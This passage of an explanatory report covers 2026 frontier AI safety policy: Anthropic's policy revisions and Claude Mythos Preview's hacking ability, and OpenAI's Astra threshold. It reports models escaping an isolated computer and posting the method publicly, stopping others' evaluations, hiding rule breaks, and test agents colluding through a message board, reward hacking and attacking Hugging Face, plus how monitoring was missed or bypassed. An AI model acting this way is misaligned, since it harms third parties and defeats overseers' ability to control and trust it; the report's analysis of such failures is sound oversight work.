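| Models that could do, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams | Log and analyse all critical development work; run ambitious security research and systematic alignment tests; publish reports that outsiders review | A strong argument that covers state-backed users, the company's own chief executive and models with dangerous goals |

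Anthropic gave up its promise of stronger safeguards later, but it did not weaken any it already had. GovAI describes this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start with demanding safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them. It now starts with modest ones and will raise them if competitors raise theirs, or if it has a clear lead.

The row on sabotage covers a model's tendencies, which the old thresholds had mostly left out. But Anthropic also removed the policy's references to hacking, which it had been assessing without a formal threshold. About six weeks later, it restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview because of that model's hacking ability.

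Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which version 3.0 defines as one that could compress two years of AI progress into one:

- Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
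- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies if several developers are equally advanced and one of them is careless. Anthropic gives this situation as its reason for rewriting the policy. The promises also do not cover a model that has a new and dangerous tendency but does not speed up AI research to that degree.

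### Risk Reports and the Roadmap

Anthropic replaced fixed triggers with two kinds of public document. The first is a Risk Report, published every three to six months, which covers all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. In each report, Anthropic must explain why the benefits justify the remaining risks. The second is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for better safeguards. Anthropic publicly grades its own progress toward these goals but does not treat them as hard commitments.

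A Risk Report suits late hazards better than a list of thresholds does, because Anthropic can include any hazard it has found, even one it didn't name in advance. The Next Web reported that in August 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed the missing classifiers and raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes the possibility that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as the models grow.

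No finding in a Risk Report requires Anthropic to stop anything. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether to go ahead. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, only if their case relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models are just as risky. The policy requires an outside review only when a report both covers highly capable models and omits important information.

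Anthropic invited outside reviews before it had to, and the reviews have been unfavorable. In its February 2026 report, the company rated the risk from automated research as very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this rating. METR could publish that conclusion, but it could not make Anthropic wait until it had a better argument.

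The Roadmap has had at least one clear success. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for such discoveries. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it met the goal in October, almost three months early. Anthropic made that judgment itself, but it did so by comparing its results with actual bounty findings.

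### A threshold that kept moving

Anthropic amended the new policy four times in its first five months:

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clarifies the threshold for AI research; states that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
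| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Redefines the threshold for novel weapons as replacing one of a small number of world-leading specialists |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Redefines the threshold for AI research again; requires Anthropic to disclose that it has redacted something |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the policy does not cover. Anthropic was already free to pause in such cases, and the clause makes that explicit. The clause could apply to any hazard, but it commits Anthropic only to considering a pause.

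The threshold for AI research was the hardest to define. Anthropic would consider it met if its models could replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research. Doubling means that two years' worth of progress happens in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in that time.

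Version 3.4 also clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI tools doubled the speed of progress but a chip shortage halved it again, leaving overall progress no faster than before. Anthropic wants to detect progress that keeps accelerating, and in this case the existing trend might continue.

The cut-off date for the August Risk Report was July 15, a week after that change. Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR had access to a private version of the report and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to distinguish that from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed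 the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic reported in a securities filing that it had met the threshold after all. Zinner explains that Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The policy allows this because it counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. Acting on a forecast makes sense when measurements lag, because by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research that caused it is already over.

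Outsiders can't easily check a forecast, though. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. The filing did not specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, and the company was still working out what meeting the threshold implied.

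### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Anthropic's case for dropping the pause rests partly on its experience with Claude Opus 4. It had expected that when a model crossed one of its thresholds, the danger would be clear enough to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, its models entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity", where Anthropic could not show whether the risk was low or high. It could take precautions itself, but the evidence was too weak to persuade anyone else.

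The company also argues that pausing while other developers continued could make the world less safe, because those with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

Karnofsky adds that the old policy gave staff a reason to deceive themselves. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach the next thresholds within two years. Those thresholds seemed to require security against state-backed hackers, which he thought the company could not achieve in time without pausing, perhaps for years. Admitting that a model had crossed a threshold would therefore have had severe consequences for the company, and people were under pressure to conclude that it had not. He also maintains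 that such policies were meant to speed up work on safeguards and prepare the way for regulation, and that a voluntary pause was never a main aim.

This last point is consistent with what Karnofsky wrote in 2024, when he recommended escape clauses. But critics object to how others at Anthropic presented the promise. Mowshowitz quotes an exchange on the forum LessWrong in which someone complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

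Hubinger says in his defence that he had described where the lines were, and had not claimed that they would never move. But Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, thinks that much of the 2023 text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, presented the commitments as far more ironclad than they proved to be, and that this showed poor judgement. He includes himself in the criticism.

The critics are right about the 2023 promise, because its exception for an extreme emergency was so narrow that a reader could fairly take the promise as unconditional. Their case is weaker from October 2024, when Anthropic widened the exception and so signaled that it might not pause if less careful rivals went ahead. Even then, the exception applied only if a rival was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Under version 3.0, as Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic may be the first to do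 so.

Neither Mowshowitz nor Habryka thinks Anthropic should have paused just because it had once said it would. But they want people to trust the company less for breaking its word, because otherwise making a promise carries no risk. Mowshowitz would also like Anthropic to stop using the word "commitment" for what he regards as statements of intent.

GovAI's researchers were rather negative about the new policy at first but became more positive as they studied it. They had doubted that Anthropic would actually pause, so they thought losing the promise mattered less than it seemed, and they preferred that the company withdraw it honestly rather than keep a promise it would not honor. They still expected the change to make the release of models with unacceptable risks more likely, and they worried that other companies would weaken their own promises without publishing anything like the Risk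 Reports. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for releasing models above a certain level of ability.

Mowshowitz also quotes Chris Painter of METR, who raised the concern that without fixed lines, danger may rise so gradually that no single moment causes alarm. One proposed answer is a retroactive if-then commitment, in which developers ask what they would have promised several years ago, had they foreseen today's models, and then keep that promise now. A person in 2020 would probably not have suggested that a company release a model in the same month that it blackmailed an engineer in most runs of a test. People who have watched models get slightly stranger every few months may find such a result easier to accept.

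Retroactive commitments could therefore cover hazards for which nobody wrote a threshold. But no one can check what a company would have promised, and people will disagree about it. Earlier judgements can also be too strict. In 2023, Anthropic thought that early abilities to survive and spread without human help would call for ASL-3. A year later it decided that they would not, at the levels it had first considered, and made that threshold a prompt for further tests. A retroactive rule would have held Anthropic to its first view even if the second was better informed. Such a rule might work best as a reason to investigate. If a finding would have shocked the company's own staff five years ago, somebody would have to explain in writing why it is acceptable now.

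### The delay of November 2026

By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic had begun to treat the speed of development as a safety question in itself. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic's October Roadmap set a new goal of developing a policy on how fast research should go, as well as on which models are too dangerous to release.

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment. Smaller-scale research would continue. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considered it infeasible and undesirable to stop AI development, but was convinced that developers needed to slow down enough to steer it safely. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and presented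 the company's measures as voluntary first steps towards the legislation he proposed.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after finishing each new frontier model before using it for research on making AI more capable. The wait is a modest measure but well suited to hazards that appear late, because staff get two weeks to find problems before the model helps build its successor, and nobody has to name the problems in advance.

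Anthropic chose when to stop and for how long, and no threshold in its policy triggered the six-week delay. This supports Karnofsky's view that a company can act cautiously without a binding promise. But because the delay was at Anthropic's discretion, outsiders had no way to predict it and have no assurance of another.

Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused "for an extended period, in a way that is importantly costly". The delay may not meet his test, because it is only six weeks long and Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during it.

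## Claude Mythos Preview: a hacking ability found after training

Before the training delay of November 2026, Anthropic had already held back in another case where none of its rules required it. On April 7, 2026, it announced a language model called Claude Mythos Preview but chose not to release it to the public. The model could find unknown security flaws in widely used software and turn them into working attacks with very little human help. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could fix their software before other developers built similar models.

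### A by-product of better programming

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of the restricted release, attributes the hacking ability to the model's general skill in coding and reasoning. Rathod (2026), a blogger, quotes the company's security testers as saying that they had not explicitly trained the model for these abilities, which were "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

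This is plausible, because repairing a security flaw and exploiting it both require understanding the same code. Outsiders can't confirm it, since the training data are proprietary, and some ordinary coding tasks may have involved security flaws. But if Anthropic is right, it would have had to make the model worse at programming to avoid the hazard, because leaving hacking out of the training plan would not have been enough.

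Modest gains in reliability at each step can also produce a large gain in hacking ability, as in any task with many steps. In a 32-step attack like the one British government testers simulate, raising each step's success rate from 90% to 96% would raise the whole attack's success rate from about 3% to about 27%, if the steps were independent.

People who followed the field could see that models were getting better at hacking. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy think tank IAPS, describes sophisticated hacking abilities in models throughout 2025 and a notable jump with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz doesn't consider Mythos Preview a break in the trend after accounting for its larger size and the time elapsed, but he adds that the renewed ability to make models larger was in effect a break itself.

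### From first use to restricted release

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 24 | Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy takes effect; staff begin wide use of an early version of the model |
| March | Some outside partners are already using the model |
| April 2 | Version 3.1 of the policy takes effect |
| April 7 | Anthropic announces the model and its restricted release |
| June 2 | Anthropic extends access to about 150 more organisations |
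| June 9 | Anthropic releases a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public |

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early signs during training suggested that the model would be very capable in general. This worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review before wide internal use. While only a small group had access, reviewers ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel, including whether the model would steal its own weights or deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities. They found no sign of consistent harmful goals, and Anthropic let staff use the unfinished model in their daily work.

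The review was mainly about whether the model might act against Anthropic. Anthropic restricted the release because of separate tests, in which the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Post-training continued in the meantime, and the model was still getting better at hacking. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an early internal checkpoint was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the version that partners had in April was much stronger.

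Anthropic found other problems while using the model internally. In one test, it asked an early version to try to escape from an isolated computer and send a message to the researcher running the test. The model did both, and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites. When a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation, it also stopped similar evaluations belonging to everyone else. In rare cases, early versions broke a rule and tried to hide it. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions, and changed the training several times in response.

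Anthropic admits it did not know how risky these versions were when it gave them to staff. The worst behaviour appeared in long working sessions on networked computers, which its automated tests do not imitate well. It was also very rare, with attempts at concealment in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 300,000 clean tests to show that a behaviour is rarer than that. Nobody could have shown that convincingly in 24 hours. Anthropic still thinks the review was worthwhile and plans to repeat it.

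The hacking ability made these failures more serious. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-behaved model so far by almost every measure, but thought it probably also posed the greatest risk from misalignment. A model that hacks well can get around more restrictions on the rare occasions when it tries, and people give a more capable model more freedom.

### How large the jump was

Anthropic compared the model with Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports further results from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models.

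| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known flaws in real software, 1,507 tasks (Anthropic) | 67% | 83% |
| Different flaws in the Firefox browser that the model could turn into an attack (Anthropic) | 1, unreliably | 4 |
| Average steps completed in a 32-step simulated attack on a company network (AI Security Institute) | 16 | 22 |
| Complete attacks on that network, out of ten attempts (AI Security Institute) | 0 | 3 |

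The first row is the least informative. As Epoch AI notes, Anthropic later revised Opus 4.6's score to 74%, and the test was probably too easy for both models by then. Mythos Preview also solved all 35 challenges in a standard set of hacking puzzles on each of ten attempts. A test can no longer measure an ability once a model gets a perfect score, so a threshold set on this one could not have distinguished Mythos Preview from a stronger model.

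For the Firefox test, Anthropic had removed some of the browser's normal protections. Almost all of Mythos Preview's successes relied on the same two flaws, but it still did better than the earlier models when the testers removed those flaws. In outside testing, the model could not find a new way out of an isolated environment that was properly configured and up to date.

The results from Britain's AI Security Institute carry more weight because Anthropic did not produce them. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. It also succeeded 73% of the time on separate expert-level puzzles that no model could solve before April 2025. But the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended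 company.

Those first results also understated the capability of the model that partners had. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports the institute's May retest with a newer version, which completed the company network in six of ten attempts and a second network in three of ten. Ten attempts are too few to distinguish six successes from three with confidence, but no earlier model had completed the second network. Epoch AI identifies this newer version as the one that partners received on April 7.

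In a review published on June 11, Epoch AI combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. A developer relying on the trend would have expected Mythos Preview's level in about November 2026 and might have planned its safeguards for then.

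These benchmarks mostly measure exploitation, which means turning a known flaw into an attack. The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. At 21 notable organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But the organisations were also spending far more on the search, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned. Epoch AI thinks the practical gain may be mostly fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

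Anthropic's announcement led with the thousands of flaws the model had found, which is the less certain part of the case. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), who helped test the model at Anthropic, give a better-supported reason for concern. They were most concerned that the model could turn flaws into parts of an attack and combine those parts into a complete one.

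### No threshold for hacking

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in force on the day of the announcement, kept the four thresholds of version 3.0, none of which concerns hacking. The sabotage threshold covers only what a model might do itself, so a model that helped a criminal shut down a hospital's computers would not cross any of the four.

Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview against all four and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. A footnote in the system card states that the restriction "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the long risk assessment it published under the policy on the same day, covers harmful actions by the model itself and excludes deliberate misuse, which was the main reason for withholding the model.

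The 2024 version of Anthropic's RSP addressed hacking. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on that version, quotes it as saying that abilities in "Cyber Operations" would "require significant investigation". Version 3.0 removed the references to hacking and took effect on the day staff began using the model. Version 3.1 followed five days before the announcement, when partners had been using the model for weeks. It didn't add a threshold for hacking either, and only restated that Anthropic could take precautions voluntarily.

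A smaller dispute is whether a publication deadline applied to Mythos Preview. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the policy gave the company 30 days to publish an analysis of certain models in internal use. Anthropic published its analysis 42 days after staff began using Mythos Preview. The post also argues that giving the model to outside customers before April 7 may have counted as public deployment, which would have made the analysis due immediately.

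The charge is hard to settle. In version 3.1, the 30 days start when Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significant new risks of the four listed kinds, or is doing large-scale research entirely on its own. Hacking ability alone would not start the 30 days, and Anthropic decides when it has made the determination. A deadline like this does little to address hazards that appear late if it starts only after the company has recognised them.

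### Project Glasswing and the route to public release

Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. The partners named at launch included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access too. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to groups that work on open-source security.

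The aim was to give defenders a head start, because Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread before long to other developers, including some that might not be careful with them. Mythos Preview had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The maintainers fixed it before Anthropic described it. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by June, partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

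Anthropic's main safeguard was choosing who could use the model. It also ran programs that monitored partners' use for three kinds of activity: uses that are almost never innocent, such as writing computer worms; uses that may be legitimate but could do great harm; and everyday security work. It blocked none of these for partners, because that would have hindered the repairs. It planned to always block the first kind in models on general release, and to block the second in many or most cases.

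Those filters were not ready in April. Anthropic planned to try them on a less dangerous Opus model before releasing models as capable as Mythos Preview. It released such a model, Claude Fable 5, to everyone on June 9, nine weeks after the announcement, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026). Fable 5's safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. That day Anthropic also introduced Claude Mythos 5, which Epoch AI found modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview.

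Nine weeks is a short time to repair the world's software, because after a flaw is found, somebody has to write a fix and every user has to install it. The head start was useful, but public release depended on whether Anthropic's filters were good enough, not on whether defenders had finished.

Legitimate security researchers need some of the help that the filters block, so in October 2026 Anthropic expanded a programme in which qualifying professionals can apply for one of three levels of access with less blocking. It also moved the Glasswing partners into the programme.

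### Was it marketing?

Some critics suspected that the restriction was partly a way to sell the model. InfoQ (2026) describes a Reddit discussion in which commenters recalled GPT-2, which OpenAI had at first withheld over safety concerns. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a sceptic who complained that Anthropic was advertising a powerful model that others could not evaluate, and wanted to know how much humans had helped it.

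Anthropic did have something to gain. The announcement brought it a lot of attention, and some of the world's largest companies began using the model in their security work. Once the free credits ran out, they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

But the restriction meant giving up sales to everyone else for the time being. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, accepted that the software industry needed time to prepare. Critics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks and that its release had caused no disaster. The strongest reply came later, when outsiders tested Mythos Preview and found a real advance. Epoch AI attributes much of the match in scores to the weaker early version and to tests that were too easy to separate the two models.

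The independent tests show that Anthropic did not invent the ability. They don't show why Anthropic restricted the model, and it may have had both motives. Wiblin, who had earlier made an alarmed video about the model, put the chance that people had overstated its abilities at about 50% in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*. Evidence since then has justified the worry about exploitation, but some of the excitement about finding flaws was probably premature.

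### A missing clause and a missing safeguard

In April 2026, Anthropic's policy had no clause about hacking, and its filters were not ready for the public. These two problems can occur separately, and they need different remedies.

When only the safeguard is missing, the company can follow its existing commitment. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* as it stood in 2025, the company could deploy or store a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards once those were in place. But if waiting becomes too burdensome, the company may weaken the rule, as Anthropic did before its first ASL-3 release. The remedy is to start work on the safeguards earlier, with a buffer large enough to cover a jump in capabilities equal to several months of progress.

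When a safety policy has no clause covering a hazard, the company decides for itself whether to hold a model back. Anthropic's policy did not require it to test for hacking ability before staff used the model, or to restrict the model after seeing the results. The policy also had no written standard for ending the restriction, so outsiders had nothing to check Claude Fable 5's safeguards against. Anthropic behaved cautiously, but another company with the same policy could have released a model like Mythos Preview in April without breaking a promise.

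Anthropic's freedom had some advantages. A threshold written a few years earlier might have relied on puzzles that every leading model could soon solve, and a simple rule against deploying the model would have kept it from the people who needed it to repair their software. But a clause can make an exception for such people. From 2024, Anthropic's ASL-3 rules allowed sufficiently trusted users monitored access, which is close to what Project Glasswing did.

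Writing such a clause would not have taken unusual foresight. OpenAI's framework already had a threshold for hacking, and Anthropic had singled out hacking for investigation in its own policy in 2024. Even after Mythos Preview, Anthropic did not list a hacking threshold among the changes in its policy revisions of late April and May 2026.

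## OpenAI's Astra: a threshold reached during development

Unlike Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's framework had a threshold for hacking, and it applied during development whether or not the company planned a release. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra might have crossed it. A few weeks earlier, other OpenAI models had broken into another company's systems during a test. OpenAI slowed its training, wrote new safety requirements, and judged within a month that Astra was safe enough to release.

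| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | OpenAI staff notice models under test reaching the open internet |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about similar activity |
| July 8–13 | Agents in a hacking test organise themselves and attack Hugging Face |
| August 7 | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra |
| August 18 | OpenAI reports a two-week pause in RL training, with its largest run still on hold |
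| August 28 | OpenAI restarts that run |
| September 1 | OpenAI rates Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient for release |
| September 28 | OpenAI publishes guidelines on safety cases for training |
| October 23 | OpenAI describes the new barriers around its training |
| December 1 | The UK AI Security Institute publishes its tests of Astra |

### What OpenAI had promised

The Preparedness Framework in force that summer dated from April 2025. In it, OpenAI sets thresholds for three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. The framework is concerned only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. An ability is High if it makes existing dangers significantly worse, and Critical if it creates a danger with no ready precedent. For hacking,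 the two levels work like this:

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a general goal |
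| What OpenAI must do during development | Secure the model; guard against misaligned actions in large-scale internal use | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security that meet a Critical standard; keep the risk sufficiently low throughout |
| What OpenAI must do before release | Put safeguards against misuse in place | Put safeguards in place that sufficiently reduce the risk |

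A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the group's members and makes the final decision, with or without the group's participation. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The promise about Critical models had a gap that any reader could have criticised in 2025. OpenAI gave several pages of examples of safeguards for High ability, with ways of testing them, but none for Critical ability. It promised to stop until it had specified some, but didn't commit to how strong they had to be. OpenAI could therefore end the halt by writing a standard and deciding that it had met it. It wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical ability.

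OpenAI's framework had also warned that a model with High hacking ability might be able to work for long periods without direction and get past the barriers and monitors around it. The company could then lose its ability to track every other risk.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026 OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, each a separate copy of a model working on its own task. Some ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High for hacking, and others ran an unreleased model that was unusually persistent. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another.

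Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened, and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The test's designers had made some of the tasks impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on these tasks usually led the search for ways to cheat, and on the evening of July 8 one of them set up a message board that others could find. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face that began on July 11.

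The agents were surprisingly well organised. One acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 agents that METR sampled at random had received work that traced back to that coordinator. The agents adopted conventions for claiming and vetoing tasks, and some risked failing their own task so that the others could learn from the result. METR concluded that together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone, so tests of a single agent could not have measured what the group could do.

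The agents could already produce answers that the automated scorer would accept, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. They had nothing to gain from the attack, so a forecast based on their incentives would have missed it. They joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task.

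Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the attack hit four services besides Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that its models also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure. California has since sued the company over the attack.

METR's figures are approximate. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied on AI agents to read most of them, though the agents were often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small passages that the agents had falsified. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR says its report notes every important redaction. The investigators also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, though they stand by their conclusions. Errors from these sources could change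 the counts, but they are unlikely to overturn the main finding that hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack nobody had asked for.

### Why nobody stopped it

The agents had been using the message board for more than two days when the attack began. Many of their runs ended early on July 12, but METR does not know why, so it is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI had intervened by then.

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team saw models under test reaching the open internet in late May, about six weeks before the attack. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised a second alert, which OpenAI traced to agents using an improvised message board. OpenAI did not stop the evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company both missed warning signs and failed to act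 on them. Better detection would have helped, but OpenAI also needed a rule for responding to alerts.

The evaluation was not covered by OpenAI's regular monitoring, which concentrated on employees' use of its models and on its largest RL runs, which OpenAI considered the riskiest work. Testing for dangers can itself be risky, because the framework requires testers to use a version of the model that almost never refuses, so that they can find out what a determined attacker could do. The model under test was therefore less restrained than the one customers used, and it was practising attacks. OpenAI later tested the safeguards on its public products at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the incident.

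Training may also have contributed. According to The Next Web, OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment, which is called reward hacking. Anthropic's researchers linked reward hacking to sabotage in late 2025, but nobody has shown that it caused the behaviour in July.

The attack did not clearly break any rule in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had not rated any of its models Critical at that point. For models with High hacking ability, the framework requires protection against misaligned actions in "large-scale internal deployment", but it does not specify whether a test with tens of thousands of agents counts. Even full preparation for the Critical threshold might not have prevented this attack.

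### From doubt to a pause

On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded from internal tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. It told the public the next day. Astra was not involved in the July attack. OpenAI acted before it was sure what the model could do, as Anthropic had with Claude Opus 4.

OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted access to networks and tools. It required monitoring wherever Astra worked as an agent, including in training and tests. It also arranged for government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required.

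Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests the delay may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April but kept training the model.

In a fuller account on August 18, OpenAI said it had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned RL run was still on hold. Smaller training runs and tests continued. After the Hugging Face attack, it had also stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. Staff then reviewed each kind of work to decide whether it could safely resume. Many Astra jobs were still waiting, and safety-related jobs had priority. OpenAI described the cost and the delay to its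 research as great.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face attack. The Astra threshold did not cause the pause, although OpenAI announced both within two weeks. OpenAI's response to the threshold was narrower. It applied its strictest security to Astra and widened the monitoring of that model.

OpenAI also wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It was already rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

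### The new monitoring

The tool-use monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August applies to GPT-5.6 Sol and any more capable model. For Astra, it covers all tool use, including outside training and tests. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting worrying activity. If the activity looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams at once. They are expected to pause the work unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

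In the worst case, about an hour passes between the first sign of serious trouble and a pause. In July the agents set up their message board more than two days before attacking Hugging Face, so an alarm this fast would have left plenty of time to pause them, provided that the system recognised the activity as serious.

The rule about unresolved alerts may be the more important change. In June OpenAI let an evaluation continue despite an unresolved alert. Under the new rule, the work stops unless somebody can show that it is harmless. This protects against hazards that nobody has named, because staff do not need to understand what a model is doing before they pause it. The rule also stops some harmless work, and the monitoring takes a lot of computing power. At OpenAI's estimate of 20%, a company that uses 10,000 chips to run its models would need about 2,000 more to monitor them.

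Much of this monitoring depends on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it acts, which may become less informative. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* warns that advanced models are becoming harder to monitor. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, sent this letter to the company's oversight bodies, apparently in October 2026. Korbak had investigated why the reasoning of models in Astra's class had become harder to monitor. The letter also quotes a public statement by "Jakub", presumably OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, that this kind of monitoring is "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction".

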